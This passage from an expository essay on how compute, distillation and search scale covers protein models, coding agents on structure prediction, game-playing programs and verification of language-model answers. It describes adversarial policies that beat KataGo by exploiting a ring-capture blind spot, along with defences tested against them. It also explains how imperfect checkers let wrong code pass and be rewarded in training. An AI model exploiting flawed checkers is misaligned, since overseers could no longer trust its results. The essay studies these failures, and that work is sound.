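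### Better guesses don't always mean better structures

A model can improve at guessing residues without learning more about a protein's shape. To measure what each model had learned about shape, Lin and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict which residues touch, using the model's internal state. They then checked the network's most confident predictions for pairs of residues far apart in the chain, taking one pair for every five residues of chain length. For a chain of 200 residues, they would check 40 pairs, and about 16 would be right with the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2.

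AMPLIFY, a model with 350 million parameters, had a perplexity of 3.17 on the new chains, far better than that ESM-2 version's 4.91. But only 21% of its top contacts were right, compared with 39% for ESM-2. We therefore can't infer how accurate predicted structures will be from a scaling law for perplexity.

To predict the effect of a mutation, a researcher can score it by how much lower a probability the model assigns to the new amino acid than to the original one. The correlation between the ranking of mutations by this score and their ranking in laboratory experiments is 1 if the two match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the correlations for four models of similar size. Lin and colleagues report the correlation for their own model, HyPLM-Flash, and how much it differs from the other three, whose correlations are calculated from those differences.

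| Model | Share of top contacts that were right | Correlation with measured mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million | 0.392 | 0.415 |
| ESMC, 600 million | 0.434 | 0.406 |
| E1, 600 million | 0.645 | 0.420 |
| HyPLM-Flash, 650 million | 0.650 | 0.409 |

The models differ greatly at predicting contacts but hardly at all at predicting the effects of mutations. HyPLM-Flash did about as well on mutations as three larger models, the 3-billion- and 15-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2 and the 6-billion-parameter ESMC, which were trained with 6 to 83 times as much compute.

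HyPLM-Flash also found contacts better than those much larger models. This may be partly because its training included predicting distances between residues in 1.6 million known or predicted structures, which is almost the same task as finding contacts. E1 did nearly as well after training only on sequences, each accompanied by related ones. The choice of training examples can apparently matter more than the number of parameters.

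Depth may be one reason the largest models gain so little on some tasks. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, skipped individual layers in 26 protein models and measured how much the later calculations changed. In the 15-billion ESM-2 model, skipping any one of many layers in the second half made little difference. Those layers mostly refined a guess that earlier layers had formed. The researchers tested only one practical task, predicting mutation effects, so the late layers might still matter for predicting structure.

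### Is the supply of sequences running out?

Sequence databases have grown greatly, but many new entries resemble old ones. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested whether more sequences still help to predict mutation effects. They used 14 AMPLIFY models with the same design and training method. Each was trained on a different yearly snapshot of the same database, from 2011 to 2024.

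Accuracy rose and fell from year to year. It declined between 2018 and 2021, even though the database gained about a billion sequences. The best correlation in any year was 0.38. Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models haven't reached saturation, because their accuracy still depends on which sequences the database contains. The evidence for this is weak because each snapshot had only one training run. Some of the variation may be chance, and accuracy that had plateaued could show a similar pattern.

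Results were more encouraging for β-lactamase, a well-studied enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics. The correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 as the database grew. But training a simple statistical model on data from one laboratory experiment with the same protein gave about 0.6 even with the oldest snapshot of the database, an improvement similar to that from roughly a decade of additional sequences.

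This evidence shows that adding the wrong kind of data can be useless for a particular task, but not that structure prediction has stopped benefiting from more sequences.

### Changing what the model predicts

Pourmirzaei, Esmaili and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation*, tried to get more from each unit of compute by changing the symbols that a model predicts. They replaced the 20 amino acid symbols, which are the same wherever an amino acid occurs, with 4,096 symbols that also carry information about the surrounding sequence, taken from a small ESM-2 model. They made another 4,096 symbols for the local shape of the backbone. They then trained standard transformers to predict the next symbol and fitted a power law to the loss.

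| What the model predicts | Exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids | 0.020 | about 4.5% |
| Symbols that carry context | 0.038 | about 8% |
| Symbols for local shape | 0.049 | about 11% |

The last column assumes that the fitted law continues to hold. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the learning curve without making it steeper, so a steeper curve would be an important result. But the losses compared here are on different sets of symbols, and a loss that falls faster doesn't guarantee better structures. The symbols that carry context also come from a model that had already learned a lot about proteins, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the symbols themselves.

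### A standard transformer trained on structures

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Apple asked in *SimpleFold* whether a structure predictor needs specialised components such as AlphaFold 2's table of residue pairs. They built a predictor from general-purpose transformer blocks, without such a table.

SimpleFold uses flow matching, a method also common in image generation. During training, the network receives structures mixed with random noise and learns which way to move the atoms to recover the original structures. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and moves the atoms in many small steps. Different starting positions can lead to different structures, which is useful for proteins that take several shapes.

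The largest version has 3 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues describe its accuracy on standard tests as competitive with the best existing models. This suggests that a transformer can learn much of the geometry that AlphaFold 2's designers built in.

SimpleFold got far more specialised help from its training data than from its network. It learned from about 9 million structures predicted by other programs, along with measured structures from the Protein Data Bank. Even if it had used all the archive's roughly 240,000 structures, about 97% of its examples would still have been predictions. Like the grid agents that learned to multiply from a program's records, SimpleFold was a general learner trained largely on the output of specialised programs.

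Pourmirzaei and colleagues also trained a standard transformer to predict structures. It receives E1's representation of the sequence and outputs symbols for local shape, which a separate network converts into coordinates. For long proteins, it produced the symbols about 1,000 times faster than AlphaFold 2 predicted structures from related sequences. But this model, too, learned from structures predicted by AlphaFold.

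Distillation from a specialised system can reduce the computation needed for good predictions, but it doesn't show that a standard transformer could have reached the same accuracy from measured structures alone. Testing this would require training a standard transformer and a specialised network on the same measured structures, with no predicted ones, and comparing their learning curves.

### Coding agents with and without databases

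Coding agents are more general still, since their developers train them for programming, writing and many other kinds of work. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on targets from CASP16, the 2024 round of the blind prediction contest. The agents had to predict the position of every atom within a time limit. They could write programs but could not use other neural networks, such as AlphaFold and ESMFold.

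In the open-book version, agents could search databases of sequences and measured structures. The best agent, Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9. In the closed-book version, without the databases, the best average was 24.1.

A made-up example gives a sense of these scores:

| Score | Residues within 1 Å | Within 2 Å | Within 4 Å | Within 8 Å |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 25% | 46% | 70% | 87% |
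| 24 | 4% | 10% | 25% | 57% |

A prediction like the first would place much of the chain roughly correctly, while in the second most residues would be too far off for the structure to be useful. In the contest, the median of the best scores was above 90, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it is a median and is based on the best of many entries.

The database of structures helped especially when it contained a close relative of the target, which could serve as a template. A program can align the two sequences, copy the backbone where they match, and rebuild the parts that differ. Agents came near AlphaFold 3's performance on targets with close templates, but their average score fell below half of AlphaFold 3's when a search found no template.

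Zheng's team concludes that people have "totally underestimated" what coding agents can do with proteins. There is a good case for this, because the agents could write a working prediction program within a limited time, without a network trained to predict structures. No general language model could have done that a few years earlier.

The scores are less impressive as a measure of how well general models understand folding, because building a structure from a template depends on a laboratory having already measured a similar one. Biologists were using this method long before AlphaFold. The targets without templates are a better test, and the agents were far behind on them. Many of the CASP16 structures have also become public since 2024, so some may have been in the agents' training data, but the low closed-book score suggests that the agents could not reproduce many of them in usable detail.

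### Choosing between two attempts

More time and more attempts would help an agent only if it could tell which attempt was best. Natural proteins tend to settle into shapes with low energy, so the more accurate attempt should often have the lower energy. Zheng's team tested whether agents could use this to choose between two attempts from the same session. The team calculated the energies using Rosetta, a long-established program for modelling proteins, and a traditional force field, a formula for the forces between atoms. Choosing by energy was barely better than choosing at random.

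One likely reason is that these energies are very sensitive to small errors. If a few atoms overlap slightly, a nearly correct structure can score worse than one with no overlaps but entirely the wrong fold. Whatever the cause, the agents had no reliable verifier, so an agent that trained on its preferred attempts would be training on a nearly random selection of them.

Specialised models can do much better at this. ESMFold2, the successor to ESMFold, estimates how reliable each of its predictions is. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2's accuracy on antibodies bound to their targets rose from 49% to 65% when it made 1,000 predictions for each and ranked them by this estimate. A version with half as many layers also reached 65% with 1,000 predictions. ESMFold2 takes about 16 seconds to predict a structure with 1,024 residues on one advanced chip, so 1,000 separate predictions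 would take a little over four hours.

Pourmirzaei and colleagues saw early signs of the same effect in their standard transformer. Its confidence in its output symbols, together with agreement among several attempts, helped identify better structures. A general design can therefore learn to judge structures, at least after training on millions of them. The coding agents had no comparable training and relied on a formula to judge theirs.

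### What GPT-6 could and could not do

Zheng's team built the test after a series of announcements in November 2026. The most detailed was OpenAI's preprint on its GPT-6 models. Using only reasoning and basic programming tools, the models designed new proteins, predicted how small molecules bind to proteins and ranked the effects of mutations. OpenAI reports that the models matched or beat specialised models on most of its computational tests.

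Predicting a complete structure was a clear exception. Head Topics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) gives average TM-scores for several generations. The TM-score runs from 0 to 1. Two unrelated structures typically score about 0.17, and a score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right.

| Model | Average TM-score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.26 |
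| Unreleased OpenAI model | 0.38 |
| ESMFold2 | 0.93 |

GPT-5.6's predictions scored no better than an unrelated structure would. The unreleased model did much better, but its average score was still well below the level that indicates a correct fold. Performance improved quickly between generations, but three models are too few to show whether this will continue.

A model could design proteins without being able to predict their shapes, because design is easier in one respect. Many different proteins can do the same job, and the designer needs to find only one, so it can choose one with a simple, regular shape. A predictor has to match one particular shape, however irregular it is.

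OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that would attach to five targets, and a partner laboratory made 322 of them. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35, or 10.9%, attached as intended. GPT-6.2 designed only the shapes. A specialised model supplied the amino acid sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported higher success rates, although the two studies may have filtered their candidates differently.

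The general models outperformed specialised programs on some computational tests. OpenAI's unreleased model met the criteria in 43.7% of attempts to build a protein around a required fragment, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* reports a larger gap in predicting where a small molecule sits in a protein, with about 93% accuracy for GPT-6.2 and 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L. All these results come from OpenAI, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the preprint.

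According to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, Xinming Tu of the company Phylo found that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein language models did. Tu and others, including the Harvard biologist Leo Chen, also found that Claude could carry out a key stage of structure prediction.

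Some scientists suspect that the models are partly repeating their training data. This is hard to rule out because OpenAI hasn't said what biological data it used. GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for known binding proteins, and 123 of them worked. Of those, 38 shared only 30% to 50% of their residues with the original, which is some evidence against simple copying. But the model could have learned from other relatives of the same protein. Designing a new sequence for a known shape is also easier than predicting the shape of an unfamiliar sequence.

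### If the agent may use a specialised model

The ban on other neural networks helps measure what the agents can do alone, but a biologist would have no reason to impose it. An agent with access to AlphaFold 3 could submit its predictions unchanged and score about as well as AlphaFold 3. The affordable reading would then hold for most single proteins, much as it does for arithmetic when a language model can call a calculator.

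Companies are already building such systems. NVIDIA, for example, offers a toolkit that lets agents search for related sequences and run OpenFold3. Most of the computation then takes place in the specialised model. The running time of programs like OpenFold3 grows with the cube of the number of residues, so a complex with twice as many residues takes about eight times as long.

Unlike a calculator, AlphaFold makes mistakes, so an agent could in principle improve on it. The agent might find a better set of related sequences, try different settings or notice that a predicted loop makes no biological sense. The contest results suggest this would be difficult, since most human groups that had thousands of AlphaFold predictions to choose from failed to pick the best one.

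An agent could also train its own specialised model. *AgentFold* (2026) describes an early attempt, in which a group of agents repeatedly changed the code of a small model based on ESMFold, trained each new version and used the results to decide what to try next. Some versions placed nearby parts of the chain more accurately, but they predicted the overall fold about as accurately as before. The training set had only 1,000 chains, and nobody has shown that the same changes would help a leading model.

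In a larger example, Lin and colleagues at Tencent say that their research agent, Hyra 2.0, trained the model HyPLM-Flash. HyPLM-Flash used less than a seventh of the training compute of the 600-million-parameter version of ESMC and predicted contacts more accurately. This is stronger evidence of what general-purpose systems can do if the agent made the important design choices itself than if it followed its developers' plan.

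The agent would also need to train the specialised model only once, and each later prediction would take no more compute than one from a model that people designed. This approach is the practical counterpart of Hutter's theoretical program, and it would satisfy even the parity reading, apart from the compute used for the initial training.

AlphaFold's design is public, so an agent that rebuilt it would be following a known method. Predicting RNA structure would be a harder test, because there is no comparably accurate method to copy. An agent would face the same shortage of measured structures as human researchers, though it might help to reduce that shortage. Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин* reports that Claude helped to produce a first complete model of a large protein particle from microscope images in 34 hours, a job that could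 otherwise take weeks. The researchers still had to make the protein and take the images, and one of Claude's suggestions in the laboratory set them back two weeks.

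## Board games: training towards perfect play

The coding agents in the previous section had no reliable way to tell a good protein structure from a bad one. In a board game, the rules determine who won, so a program can play as many games as its computing power allows and get a correctly labelled example from each.

Games such as chess, Go and Hex also have an exact ceiling. They involve no chance or hidden information, so every position is a win, a loss or a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Perfect play means never turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

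For small enough games, a computer can find perfect play by working backwards. To build a chess endgame tablebase, for example, it starts from every possible checkmate and marks the positions from which a player can force one, then the positions from which a player can force those, and so on. Tablebases now cover every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A game starts with 32, and nobody has a practical way to extend the tables that far. Full-sized chess and Go also have a performance ceiling, but nobody knows how far below it the best programs are.

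Players therefore measure strength by results against each other. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 to about 91%.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, by alternating amplification and distillation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe one round roughly as follows:

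1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. A neural network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who is winning in the positions they lead to.
2. The program chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. These choices are usually much stronger than the network's first suggestions.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
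4. The network trains to predict both the search's preferences and the winner.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the search tries move A in 80% of its simulations and move B in 20%, while the network had given each a probability of 50%. The part of the training error that compares the network's probabilities with the search's percentages is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network also assigns 80% and 20%, and the network then has nothing more to learn from the search about this position.

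The final version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

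The network played almost as well without looking ahead as AlphaGo Fan did with search and 176 graphics processors. Distillation had clearly worked, but even after the network had spent millions of games learning to imitate the search, adding search still raised its rating by 2,130 points. At that distance, the formula gives the network alone about one win in 200,000 games. Some of the gap exists because the tournament search was longer than the one used in training. A network of fixed size may also be unable to store everything that a search can work out for a particular position.

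The ratings don't show whether AlphaGo Zero was close to perfect Go. Its progress had slowed greatly by the end of training, but *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) suggests that a much larger network might have become stronger in the same training time. This is uncertain because it is extrapolated from Connect Four and Pentago, which are far simpler games. The network's size could still explain the slowdown, as it did for the small speech recognisers that Hestness and colleagues trained.

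### One method for three games

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) contrasts this with earlier chess programs, which were so closely tuned to chess that adapting them to another game would have taken a lot of work. AlphaZero became superhuman at all three games. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game using a perfect simulator of that game, and few tasks outside games have such a simulator.

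Specialised knowledge still saves a great deal of compute. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, follows AlphaZero's method but adds features its developer designed for Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that these changes made training several orders of magnitude more efficient than in earlier programs of this kind. In chess, the top engine is Stockfish, which combines a search that people have refined over many years with a small neural network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its April 2026 rating as 3652, compared with 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open version of AlphaZero.

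### Hex on small boards

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studies what happens at the ceiling using Hex, a game small enough for perfect play to be known. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no draws, and if both players play perfectly, whoever moves first wins.

A program called MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set its rating at zero, so every imperfect player has a negative rating. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 versions during training and had them play about 700 million games, with each pair of programs taking turns to move first.

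For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating reached with a given amount of training compute. Every curve starts flat, at the level of random moves, then rises by about 500 Elo points with each tenfold increase in compute, and flattens again at a rating of zero. On every board, the best networks scored about evenly against MoHex.

The rise is nearly straight until close to the ceiling. Along the straight part, a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the games. Jones compares this to a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In that game, a player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. Training on Hex may resemble collecting strategies, where the player who has found the best one wins, but Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

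Each step up in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore takes roughly 118,000 times as much compute as on a 3×3 board. Even so, it took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued to 19×19, the size of a full Go board, the compute needed would rise by another factor of 280 million, and the same card would need around 97,000 years. Nobody could confirm that the result was perfect, because there is no perfect player to test it against.

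These experiments support the claim that a system can reach perfect play in Hex with enough compute, and that on small boards the amount needed is practical. On larger boards, reaching perfect play with the same method soon takes more compute than is practical.

### Exchanging training for search

All of these programs examined 64 positions per move. Jones also varied the search from one position to 512 for networks trained on the 9×9 board. More search made each network stronger. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that a formula fitted to part of this data accurately predicted the rest.

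Programs could therefore reach the same strength with more training or more search. A program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much compute per move to play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

Suppose a program has used 10¹⁵ operations in training and needs 3 × 10⁸ operations per move to reach a certain strength. With ten times the training it needs only a fifteenth as much per move:

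| | Training | Each move |
|---|---|---|
| Less training, more search | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| More training, less search | 10 × 10¹⁵ | 0.2 × 10⁸ |

The extra training takes 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and saves 2.8 × 10⁸ on each move, so it reduces total computation only after about 32 million moves, or roughly 800,000 games at 40 moves each. For a single match, search takes far less computation. Jones had expected this kind of difference, since a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

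The value of distillation therefore depends on how often people will use the result. This rate is also for one small game and may not hold for other tasks.

### Why ratings mislead near the ceiling

A rating depends on scores, and the best possible score against a perfect opponent is usually a half. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a program can never beat a perfect opponent, so its score is half the share of games it draws.

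| Games lost out of 1,000 | Score | Elo relative to perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10% | −382 |
| 100 | 45% | −35 |
| 10 | 49.5% | −3.5 |
| 1 | 49.95% | −0.3 |

Reducing a program's losses from 800 to 100 raises its rating by about 347 points. Reducing them from 100 to 10 is a larger proportional improvement but adds only 31 points, and going from 10 to 1 adds about three. A rating curve can therefore look flat while a program is still eliminating nine tenths of its remaining losses.

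The same applies to Hex, even without draws, because a perfect opponent wins every game in which it moves first. Jones describes a program rated 50 points below perfect play as almost equal to it. By the formula, such a program would score about 43% against a perfect player. Since it could win only the games it started, it would lose about one in seven of the games it should have won.

Draws have the same effect when top engines play each other. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (Schröder) reports 27,000 games in which Stockfish 18 won 8,829, drew 16,773 and lost 1,398. Its score of 63.8% corresponds to a lead of about 98 Elo points. Without the draws, its record of more than six wins per loss would correspond to a lead of about 320. *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* (Kaufman, 2021) notes that rating players only by wins and losses has the advantage that improvements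 don't seem to shrink when engines have more time to calculate.

The Elo gain indicates how many points Stockfish is likely to score, and the ratio of game pairs won to lost indicates how one-sided the decisive games are. Neither is the true measure of strength, and they can change independently. According to its release notes, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over the previous version and won up to 12 times as many game pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points, but won only a little more than three times as many pairs as it lost.

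Correspondence chess is a similar case, because players have days or weeks for each move and the best use engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) explains that draws had become so common among the leading players that ratings stagnated and no longer separated them well. The international federation wanted a new rating system partly for this reason.

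Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, estimates that perfect play would have a rating of about 4000, because he believes a player of that strength could always hold a draw. I wouldn't put much weight on this number, since he gives no calculation and an Elo rating depends on the opponents as well as the player. Rebel's *time odds matches* describes a similar prediction from the 1990s, that all games would be drawn once engines could look 14 half-moves ahead, which turned out to be wrong.

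Perfect play may not earn the highest rating. In a drawn chess position, every move that preserves the draw counts as perfect, but some of these moves may give a fallible opponent many chances to go wrong and others none. A player who chose among them at random might draw games that Stockfish would win. Giving Stockfish access to endgame tablebases raises its rating only slightly, partly because it already plays most of the endings they cover well enough.

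### Distilling Stockfish into a network without search

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from a search that was still improving. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested distillation from a teacher that was already strong. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and used about 24 years of computing time on one processor.

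They then trained standard transformers to predict the estimates. On each turn, the network rates every legal move separately and plays the one with the highest rating, without calculating any replies. Memorising the answers would not be enough, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before.

| System | Search | Elo in the researchers' tournament | Puzzles solved |
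|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | no | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
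| Stockfish 16, the teacher | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer reached grandmaster level against people in fast online games, with a rating of 2895. Its rating against other programs on the same site was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

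The network was still 412 Elo points below its teacher in the tournament, which means it would be expected to score about 8.5% in games between them. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation remains out of reach, and they don't know whether larger networks would be enough. Doubling the size from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 points.

Part of the gap comes from missing information. The network receives the current board but not the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which would allow a player to claim a draw. The training data also gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so in a completely winning position the network could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. The researchers added rules to deal with both problems, and in some won positions they used Stockfish to choose among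 the network's top moves.

Better training and design have improved results since the first version of this work. *Stop Regressing* (2024) describes a training method that gives the network partial credit for estimates close to Stockfish's. With it, the largest transformer solved about as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations, and Ruoss and colleagues adopted the method for the results above. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, presents a transformer adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it plays better than their own networks of similar size and uses less compute. As with KataGo, knowledge of the game made the general design more efficient.

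General language models were much weaker. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, reached a rating of 1755 against other programs in Ruoss and colleagues' tests. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* found no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words, as of April 2026.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

A program's rating measures how well it does against the opponents it has played. Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for opponents that KataGo would do badly against. They trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo and having it learn only from its own moves. While searching, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

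The adversary was trained with about 14% as much compute as KataGo. It won 97% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs.

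The adversarial program wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

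KataGo beats professionals but loses to the adversary, which amateurs can beat. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle, because they place all players on a single scale of strength. A perfect player would never lose from a winning position, as KataGo does against the adversary, so KataGo's worst play is very far from the ceiling, however good its average play is.

Self-play did not correct this fault, because KataGo learned from games against itself in which apparently neither side could attack such a ring effectively. Search didn't reliably help either, since it uses the same network to evaluate positions. The fault resembles a mistaken belief shared by all the copies in Christiano's scheme.

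Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new adversaries against each. The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun to use, was to include ring positions in the program's training. The second was to run nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns to train against each other. The third was to train a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's type of network, in case that type of network caused the weakness.

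| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions.

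The defences had some effect. KataGo quickly learned to beat any fixed adversary, and further search often helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, the 65% in the table fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. But each defence protected mainly against the attacks already in its training data. A person would find the new rings much like the old ones and no harder to defend against.

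Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. But in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. They also suggest training a population of different players, since this might uncover such attacks without anyone looking for them.

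## Reasoning tests: more training, more attempts and wrong answer keys

Developers measure much of the progress of language models with tests of mathematics, programming and science. A program usually marks these tests, either by comparing the model's final answer with an answer key or by running the model's code through software checks. The tests resemble board games, where the rules determine who won, but people write the answer keys and checks separately for each problem, and they make mistakes.

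A model can do better on a question by reasoning longer before it answers, as GPT-5 did with long multiplication. It can also do better by making many attempts, if a vote, another model or a program then selects one. Both methods are forms of amplification. Developers distil the gains into the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts.

### Many attempts at the same problem

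*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. One of its tests was SWE-bench Lite, in which models fix faults in real open-source software. A model from the company DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. At the time, the best single-attempt result by any system was 43%.

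Coverage kept rising over a ten-thousandfold range of attempts, but each further gain took many more of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the pattern with a power law:

−ln(coverage) = a·k^(−b)

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are fitted constants. The two DeepSeek results put b at about 0.21. If the formula held exactly, the model would need about 7,000 attempts per problem to reach 75% coverage and nearly 900,000 to reach 90%. Two results aren't enough to establish the curve, but they give an idea of how many attempts higher coverage would take.

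The chance of solving any single problem rises much faster than this with more attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has a 99.5% chance of at least one success in 50. But if it succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, even 250 attempts give it a 22% chance. The model solves most of the easy problems in its first attempts, so coverage then depends on problems where it rarely succeeds.

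Coverage is also a best case, because it assumes that something can recognise the right attempt. A formal proof checker can do this, but software is usually checked with tests, which wrong code sometimes passes.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, argue that an imperfect checker puts an upper limit on accuracy that no number of attempts can remove. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 10% of its attempts. The checker accepts every right answer, but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and all of them pass. Of the 900 wrong attempts, 45 pass. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

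45 / (100 + 45) ≈ 31%

Now suppose the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer or it runs out of attempts:

| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| 15 | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 69% | 31% | 0% |

More attempts make the user more likely to get an answer, but in every row 31% of the answers the user gets are wrong. A better checker would help much more. If it accepted only 0.5% of wrong answers, about 4% of accepted answers would be wrong.

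The problem is worse for hard questions. If the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts, the same checker accepts about 50 wrong answers for each right one. Extra attempts are supposed to help mainly with these questions, since the model has usually solved the easier ones already.

Stroebl and colleagues examined two common programming tests whose checks covered only some of the ways code can fail. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed these checks. A weak model with unlimited attempts therefore could not match the accuracy of a sufficiently strong model in a single attempt. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the best number of attempts can be fewer than ten.

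### Training on successful attempts

Reinforcement learning uses repeated attempts during training, so that the model needs fewer of them afterwards. A typical step goes like this:

1. The model makes, for example, 16 attempts at a problem.
2. A checker gives each right attempt a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

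If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is −0.5. Each right attempt is then 1.5 above the average and each wrong one 0.5 below it, so each right attempt has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts gets all 16 wrong about 85% of the time, so problems it rarely solves provide little training signal.

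The checker's mistakes also affect training. With the checker in the example above, 31% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong, and the model would learn to produce more like them.

### An S-shaped curve with a limit

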